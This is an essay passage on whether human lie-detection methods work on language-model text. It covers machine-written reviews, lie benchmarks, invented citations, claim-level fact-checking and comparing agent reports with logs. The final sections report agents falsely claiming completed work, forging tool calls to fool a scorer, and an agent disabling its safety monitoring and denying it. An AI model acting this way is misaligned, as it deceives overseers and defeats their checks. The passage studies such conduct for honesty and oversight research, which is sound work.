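Researchers can instead train a model to lie, but then they have to show that it still holds the belief it denies. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many existing models trained this way don't meet that requirement. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue more generally that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

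### When the grader distrusts vague answers

Suppose a researcher asks a language model to label another model's replies honest or dishonest, and the grader tends to label vague replies dishonest. Detail would then predict the labels very well because the labels were partly based on detail. The flawed field studies of children's statements were circular in the same way.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), language models judged statements by people, and one model treated vagueness as a sign that the speaker "may be withholding information or being evasive".

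MASK mostly avoids the problem because its grader only extracts the answer. But it doesn't count non-committal replies, such as those that report what "some people say", as lies, and these replies are probably the most heavily hedged. Anyone who compared MASK's lies with its honest answers could therefore underestimate how much models hedge when they have a reason to lie.

### Hotel reviews by people and machines

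The best-known studies of cues in machine text concern hotel reviews. Markowitz and colleagues compared ChatGPT's reviews with people's, 1,200 in all, and did the same with 900 news headlines. The machine text was more analytic, emotional and descriptive, but harder to read. Programs could distinguish machine text from human text with 66% to 86% accuracy.

Giorgi and colleagues compared three sets of 400 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, made up of genuine TripAdvisor reviews, reviews by people who had not stayed there, and reviews by ChatGPT. They used the words in each review to estimate thirteen traits of its author, including age, empathy and personality, and trained a program to sort the reviews using these traits. They also tried other features for comparison.

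The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a program scores a random review of one kind above a random review of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the program used | ChatGPT or honest guest? | ChatGPT or lying person? | Honest guest or lying person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the review and of its words | 0.981 | 0.957 | 0.585 |
| Thirteen estimated traits | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
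| Word categories from LIWC | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.815 |
| A language model's representation of the text | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.959 |

Length alone almost perfectly separated ChatGPT's reviews from those of honest guests, but it hardly separated honest guests' reviews from those of people who lied. ChatGPT had a 120-word target, unlike the guests on TripAdvisor. The result confirms that a program can succeed by recognising ChatGPT's writing rather than deception.

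Even the 0.959 for honest and lying people may partly reflect where the reviews came from, since people wrote the honest ones for other travellers and the false ones for researchers.

On 11 of the 13 traits, ChatGPT's reviews were more like those by people who lied than those by honest guests. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that deceptive text may differ from truthful text whether a person or a machine writes it. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT and the people who lied had received the same instructions.

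*MAiDE-up* extends the comparison to ten languages, with equal numbers of reviews from GPT-4 and Booking.com. In English, adjectives made up 15.5% of GPT-4's words and 13.7% of the guests' words. GPT-4's reviews were also slightly longer and harder to read, scoring 54.6 against the guests' 66.3 on a scale where higher means easier. The pattern held in most of the other languages, but the real German reviews had more adjectives than the machine ones, and there was no reliable difference in Korean.

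These studies use "descriptive" to mean rich in adjectives, which differs from the detail content analysts look for. One of GPT-4's sample reviews praises "clean and well-furnished rooms" and a central location. One real guest names a helpful receptionist, Mr. Omar, and another complains about mould in the bathroom. An analyst using criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) or reality monitoring (RM) would probably score the real reviews higher, although nobody has scored the collection with either method. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to keep its style, tone and sentence structure consistent, so some of what they measured came from their prompt.

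Such differences can disappear when the model changes. In a side test by Giorgi and colleagues, ChatGPT's reviews differed reliably from honest guests' reviews in the author's estimated age and gender, but GPT-4's did not.

All three studies compare machine authors with human ones, so none can show how a model writes when it lies.

### Do personal details make a text seem human?

Readers have trouble even telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,600 people a total of 7,600 self-descriptions, some from real dating, job and holiday-rental profiles and others written by language models. In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or giving them immediate feedback made almost no difference.

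People tended to make the same mistakes, so they weren't guessing at random. When they explained their judgments, many said that details about family and life experiences suggested a human author. People were also more likely to think a human had written a profile if it used the first person or mentioned family, but neither feature was reliably more common in the human profiles.

Repetition and nonsense did help distinguish machine text from human text. Other readers, who rated the profiles without being asked who wrote them, found the machine text repetitive more often than the human text (12.7% against 7.1%) and nonsensical more often (13.6% against 9.6%). A simple rule based on those two ratings would have been right 58.8% of the time. People judging who wrote the profiles did use these cues, but they also relied on misleading ones, such as taking grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine,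 although human profiles contained more of them.

The researchers then selected machine profiles that had the features people associate with human authors. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. An experience claim such as "my daughter and I love hosting" can therefore make a profile more convincing, but it isn't evidence that the author has a daughter or is human. The models used in the study predate ChatGPT, and newer ones may repeat themselves less, which would remove one of the few cues that worked.

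### One model with permission to lie

Researchers can easily get true and false statements from one model. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes 17 instructions such as "Lie when answering the following question", with similar instructions to be honest. But its method detects lies by asking the model unrelated questions afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the model's lies sounded different from its true statements.

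Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, did compare the wording. At an Italian science festival, players questioned two agents about an invented crime, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but one had to tell the truth while the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each agent four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

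| In an average answer | Truthful agent | Agent allowed to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Questions back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Answers with at least one hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |

The difference in hedging corresponds to about d = 0.42. This fits theories, reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues, in which human liars hedge to protect themselves. However, some of the same hedges might count in CBCA as doubts about one's own account, which are a sign of truth.

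Players picked the right agent in 56.6% of 415 completed games. A program that used answer length, hedges, questions and ellipses picked correctly 75.6% of the time in cross-validation. Always choosing the agent with shorter answers would have been right 60.8% of the time. Players who accused an agent directly did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

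The program had an advantage over an analyst with one statement because it could compare two agents in the same case. By the earlier conversion, choosing correctly between two agents 75.6% of the time corresponds to d = 0.98, so the best accuracy with only one agent's answers would be about 69%.

It's also unclear whether these are cues to lying. The researchers labelled every answer by the agent's role, but the agent that was allowed to lie could have told the truth in many of its answers. That agent was also the guilty one in the story, so it had more to hide. Testing an equally guilty agent that was told to be truthful would help separate the effects of guilt from those of lying. The result is promising, but it comes from only three scenarios and still needs that test, as well as repeats of the game with other models and languages.

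### The same words, true and false

In Liars' Bench, a cue can look excellent and still fail to distinguish lies from honest answers. The collection contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, divided into seven sets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes several of the sets. In one, a model claims to be human or to have some other property it doesn't have. In another, it gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it answers correctly elsewhere, and in a third, it denies knowing the answer.

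Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined the false denials closely. For the model Llama 3.3, 125 of the 139 lies in this set deny knowing the answer. A rule that calls every such denial a lie therefore reaches an AUC of 0.916 without using any other information. Because the rule gives only a yes or a no, the share f of honest replies that it wrongly flags follows from the AUC:

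(125/139 + 1 − f)/2 = 0.916, so f is about 0.07

But some denials of knowledge are honest. The sentence "I do not know the answer." appears word for word in 78 lies and 112 honest replies, so its wording can't distinguish them. The rule works on the whole set only because few of the honest replies deny knowledge, and it would fail in a set where models often lacked the information to answer.

A judge can still do better than chance on identical replies if it uses information other than the reply. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it got wrong every time. The researchers then paired all 120 questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one". Three other models judged which replies were lies, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

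The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. One judge's own ability to answer a question predicted the label even better, with an AUC of about 0.82. Among questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, the researchers found no reliable signal.

EleutherAI used the same idea in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. In its text-only method, a small model gives its own answer to the question, rewrites the suspect model's reply as plain claims without hedging or emphasis, and then judges whether the reply is deceptive. The method averaged an AUC of 0.926 on the contest's validation sets, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised this only to 0.945.

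This is closer to fact-checking than to content analysis. Under the instructions, a reply is deceptive if any claim in it is "confidently stated yet false", so an honest error would count as deception. EleutherAI did notice one possible cue in the wording, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. Models sometimes seemed to hedge or delay before asserting something false, although they could deny something true at once.

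### Do cues carry over to other lies and other models?

Hopkins and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 3 to detect whether the author of a transcript had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lies used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds. A detector trained on false denials of one skill also worked when a model deliberately played bad chess, which involves pretending to lack a skill. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The researchers concluded that the detectors had learned surface features of each situation.

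Larger models did well without any training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a transcript contained a lie. But a model that large can check many of the claims against its own knowledge, so its success doesn't show that lies have a recognisable style.

Researchers have tested transfer between models mainly with detectors that read a model's internal activity, and those can also depend on wording. Al Zami and colleagues built one by comparing how a model behaves when it plays honest and deceptive characters. For three of the four models, it ranked lies better than detectors trained on a single dataset did, but it failed for Qwen. On false denials, it responded mainly to the wording of the denial. Moustafa and colleagues tested a simple detector on a Mistral model. It reached an AUC of up to 0.84 on false claims about the model itself, but only about 0.14 on denials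 of knowledge, where it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

If a detector that reads a model's internal activity can fail in this way, a count of hedges or details from one set of lies is a weak basis for judging another set. Few studies have tested whether a wording cue found in one model's lies also works on another model's.

### Are wrong answers better stories?

Honest errors may have a distinctive style. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) used a program trained on Reddit posts to score replies in three collections from 0 to 1 on how much they read like stories. The effect sizes below come from the published averages and standard deviations.

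| Collection | Hallucinated replies | Truthful replies | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 |

In all three, the hallucinated replies were more story-like. If this were also true of long accounts, a reader who trusts a vivid and coherent narrative would be more likely to believe an error than a correct answer.

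The evidence about machines is weaker than the table suggests. People wrote the original replies in FaithDial, and BEGIN mixes replies by people with replies by early models such as GPT-2. HaluEval compares ChatGPT's hallucinations with reference answers, and there the difference almost disappears. None of the three compares a model's errors with its own correct answers.

### An experiment with one model's truths, errors and lies

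No published study seems to have applied CBCA, RM or the verifiability approach (VA) to true statements, honest errors and lies from a single model. *DECOR* (2026) does something similar, using a theory of how people mislead each other to look for distortions of information in a model's text. It did better than other text-only methods in its own tests. The rewriting experiment by Pfründer and colleagues used an RM score, but the model was editing people's stories.

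Researchers could run the missing experiment with written records of small incidents, such as a late delivery or a lost key. The same model would write an account of each incident under four conditions:

- *Truth.* It receives the correct record and a request for an accurate account.
- *Error from a wrong record.* It receives the same request, but the researchers have changed one fact in the record.
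- *Error from a gap.* The record lacks that fact, and the request asks for it without any pressure to invent an answer.
- *Lie.* It receives the correct record and a reason to misstate that fact, such as avoiding a refund.

In separate conversations, the researchers would ask neutral questions about each record to establish the elicited belief. They would drop any "lie" that agrees with that belief. If a reply to a gap admits that the fact is missing, they would put it in a separate group. Trained coders would then score the accounts without seeing the prompts or knowing the conditions.

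Accounts based on a wrong record should score about the same as true ones, because the model is given nothing that shows the record is wrong. If they score lower, the altered records probably read oddly, and any difference for lies would be suspect too. Lower scores for lies alone would suggest that the cue is linked to the attempt to mislead. If answers invented to fill gaps also scored low, the cue might instead depend on whether the model had a record to work from.

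Each group needs about 15.7/d² accounts for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% threshold. That is 63 accounts for d = 0.5 and 251 for d = 0.25. The 251 accounts should each describe a different incident, because repeated accounts of one incident would share its peculiarities. Repeating the test with another model would then show whether the cue is a sign of lying or part of one model's style.

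The model could write a thousand accounts in an afternoon, but people would need much longer to code them on nineteen criteria. If researchers used another language model to code the accounts, they would first have to check its scores against those of human coders, and they would have to hide the labels from it.

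## Can a machine's statements be judged by whether they can be checked?

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and the chatbot answers that a court settled the point in *Harlow v. Dean* (2014). The tenant might trust the answer more because it names a case that anyone could look up, which treats checkability as a cue that the answer is true. A tenant who searches for the case uses checkability as a procedure, and may find that no such case exists.

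The verifiability approach (VA) relies on the cue, since it scores an alibi before anyone has phoned the neighbour.

### Precise, checkable and invented

The cue works only if the author expects to be checked and has something to lose. A model may produce case names just because legal arguments usually contain them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

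*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving invented material by November 2026. His quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. But his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it can't show how often models invent cases.

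Experiments can measure how often models give references that can't be found. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it in full, including an identifier that leads to the paper. In 55.4% of the responses, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026, and rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%.

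An invented reference can have the same checkable details as a real one, including a title, authors, a journal, a year and an identifier. A coder who counted these details would score both about equally, so the count would be almost no help in telling which reference was real.

Refusals are an even bigger problem for the cue. Claude Opus 4.8, the model with the lowest rate, declined 52.1% of the prompts because it could not supply reliable details. Declining is the right response when a model doesn't know the answer, but a refusal contains nothing to check, so VA would score it below an invented reference. When Opus 4.8 did answer, it invented the paper 21.3% of the time.

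A reference can also be partly real. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references that give wrong details for real ones. In the biomedical test, models that named a real paper with a working identifier got the authors right only 51.7% of the time. They usually went wrong by inventing co-authors. One response gave the correct title of a cardiovascular study but an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics, a mistake that someone who checked only the title would have missed.

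These models had been asked for complete references, so they could avoid checkable details only by refusing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models both with and without such a request. When the models were asked for references, between 11.4% and 56.8% of their citations appeared to be invented, depending on the model. Their 3,030 answers to questions on the same topics without that request contained no formal citations. The percentages may be slightly too high, because 8 of 75 citations that Naser's program had classed as invented turned out to be real.

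Asking the models for checkable details resembles the information protocol of the Verifiability Approach (VA), which helps only if honest people add such details and liars don't. The models added them whether or not they had a real paper to cite.

Web search does not fully stop AI systems from inventing links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten older systems that could search the web. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links had probably never existed. They counted a dead link as invented if a large web archive had no copy of the page, so a few may have been real pages that nobody archived.

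The number of links, the closest equivalent to VA's count, was a poor guide to their quality. Google's research agent gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% were probably invented. OpenAI's gave 41, and 3.5% were probably invented. That rate was lower than those of six of the eight simpler search systems, which gave between 3 and 24 links.

People don't always check what they could. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a scan found 50 submissions to a machine-learning conference with invented references that peer reviewers had not flagged. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of published biomedical papers, which found that one paper in 277 cited a nonexistent paper in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not show whether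 the cause was careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research.

These experiments don't refute VA as a test for lies, because the models had no apparent reason to mislead anyone and VA isn't meant to catch honest errors. But readers seldom know whether a false answer is an error or a lie, and VA would encourage them to trust an error that comes with a precise reference.

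Other cues may be more useful. Naser trained a program to recognise invented references from their text alone. When tested on references from models not used in its training, it ranked an invented reference as more suspicious than a real one 83% of the time. By the earlier conversion, that would allow about 75% accuracy if half the references were invented. Agreement between models was a better sign, since 95.6% of the works that at least three models cited were real. These cues can help a reader decide which references to look up first.

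Looking up the links works better still. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share confirmed as broken fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of the links, for example because a website blocked automated visits. A link can also work even though the page doesn't support the claim.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes the usual way to check one. A program splits the answer into single claims, compares each with an outside source and combines the results. FActScore, a 2023 method that *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) cites, uses this approach to measure factual precision:

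factual precision = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a chatbot describes a guesthouse:

> "The guesthouse opened in 1987 and has nine rooms. It allows dogs, and breakfast is included. You should book early for August."

A checker compares this statement with the guesthouse's website. The labels come from *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). *Conformal Factuality Control* also labels irrelevant claims and counts only supported claims as successes. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) exclude pure advice because it can't be true or false.

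| Claim | What the website shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1987 | It opened in 1978 | Non-factual |
| It has nine rooms | Nine rooms | Supported |
| It allows dogs | Dogs are welcome | Supported |
| Breakfast is included | Nothing about breakfast | Unverifiable |
| Book early for August | – | Left out as advice |

The answer scores 2/4 = 50%. This doesn't mean that half of it is false, because breakfast may well be included.

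The score also depends on how the program splits the text, as *DecMetrics* warns. If it keeps the first sentence as one claim, there are three claims and only the one about dogs is supported, so the score falls to 33%. A careless checker might see the nine rooms on the website and accept the whole sentence, which would raise the score to 67%. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that programs repeatedly accept compound claims on partial evidence. It also reports mistakes caused by web pages from the wrong date.

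Programs can accurately split text into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one matched the original answer, 13 were hard to understand without more context, and only three were missing. But accurate splitting doesn't show how small the claims should be. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed, because splitting can add noise as well as improve accuracy.

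Checking seems to work best when the source is complete and the claim is precise. *SoK* describes a system called VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed company data and tests the arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. Few other subjects have records as orderly as company accounts.

An answer can also pass every check and still mislead. If the chatbot writes that the guesthouse is 200 metres from the beach but leaves out the cliff in between, its claim is supported, yet it misleads a traveller with a pushchair. The formula also doesn't measure completeness, so an answer that gave only the number of rooms would score 100%.

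Factual precision therefore measures accuracy, not honesty. The wrong opening date would lower the score by the same amount whether it came from an old web page or from a user's instruction to make the guesthouse seem newer. To tell these cases apart, we would have to elicit the model's belief about the date. Ren and colleagues point out that many tests presented as measures of honesty really measure accuracy.

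### Comparing action reports with logs

A model's reports of its own actions are often easier to check than its claims about the world, because the software that runs an agent usually records each file the agent opens and each command it runs. Sometimes a list of the model's tools is enough to check a report. In 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it often described actions it had not taken. The model claimed to have run code although it had no tool to do so, and in one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. A concrete detail like the laptop could make a human account more convincing.

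According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI later trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. That training does not seem to have solved the problem in later models. When GPT-5.6 models left files unread in the researchers' file-review tests, they claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap in 93.6% of runs.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but they had told the reader their review was incomplete.

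Developers now track false claims of completion too. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's published test reports for its Claude 5 models include scores for such claims, and that OpenAI's report for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. A claim passed on this way is a kind of hearsay, and the reader needs the helper's log to check it.

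*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 coding sessions recorded from developers' real work. A typical session had 59 actions, but its final report contained four claims. On average, reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, so these omissions alone are not a sign of dishonesty.

The researchers also compared individual claims with the logs. In the table, a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code.

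| Claim in the report | What the log shows | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent searched the test files but never ran the tests | No |
| "Created PR #117." | The agent read about an automated test run but never created a PR | No |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | The agent ran the command that posts the comment | Yes |

Checking the log distinguishes between the claims about the two numbered PRs, but counting checkable details would not, because the claims are equally precise and easy to check.

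Some false reports may come from the agent's own plan. Agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps they had announced, and the further they departed from a plan, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. An agent that planned to run the tests may therefore report a result it never obtained. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that this pattern doesn't show intent.

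Checking thousands of reports requires automation, which also makes mistakes. The researchers used simple rules to match some claims with the logs and a language model to judge the rest. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. They found support for only 29 of the 66 claims the model had accepted, and for seven of the 33 it had rejected. The model was therefore too lenient to rely on as a checker. The researchers chose the sample to cover each kind of verdict, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make false claims.

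### What a log can't settle

A log may not record everything that matters. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where they could trigger hidden code by accident. The code left a file behind when it ran, but some agents deleted or overwrote that file, and in one run an agent put its own report in the same place without triggering the code. Someone who looked only at the final files could have missed code that ran or concluded that it ran when it hadn't. To find out what had happened, the researchers needed a separate history of every file change, which also exposed reports that falsely denied the code had run.

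An agent may be able to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried various ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained forged tool calls. These agents seem to have responded to the prospect of a check, as VA assumes human liars do, but they responded by forging evidence. VA would miss this, as it would miss a suspect who persuades a friend to confirm a false alibi. Logs are therefore much better evidence if the agent cannot edit them.

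Claims about results, which made up about a third of the claims in the coding reports, are harder to check than claims about actions. A log can show that an agent changed a file and ran the tests, but "the bug is fixed" may still be false if the tests don't cover the bug. "I didn't change the settings" is also hard to confirm unless the log records every change.

Claims about motives are even harder to check. If an agent writes that it skipped six files because they were duplicates, a reader can use a log to confirm that it skipped them and compare the files to confirm that they were duplicates. Neither check can establish that the agent skipped them for that reason, since it might have stopped early and produced the explanation afterwards.

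A mismatch between a report and the log doesn't show whether the report was an error or a deception. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by defining overclaiming without reference to intent. In the hidden-code experiment, agents triggered the code in 62 runs. They expressed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of those runs, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem. So in at least 33 runs, an agent expressed awareness of the risk and still left the problem out of its report. Complete ignorance can't explain those omissions, but the agents may have treated the problem as irrelevant to the task.

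ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. OpenAI could establish that the denial was false, but not why the agent acted this way. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents involved were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

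Researchers could test whether an agent's false report is a lie or an error by copying its session just before it writes the report. They would ask the copy neutrally which files it had opened and let the original finish as usual. If both wrongly listed an unread file, error would be the more likely explanation. If the copy answered correctly but the original claimed to have read everything, the report would contradict the belief the agent expressed when asked, which would be much stronger evidence of a lie. But the question might prompt the copy to look back through the session. Its correct answer would then show that the information was available, not that the original had used it when writing the report.
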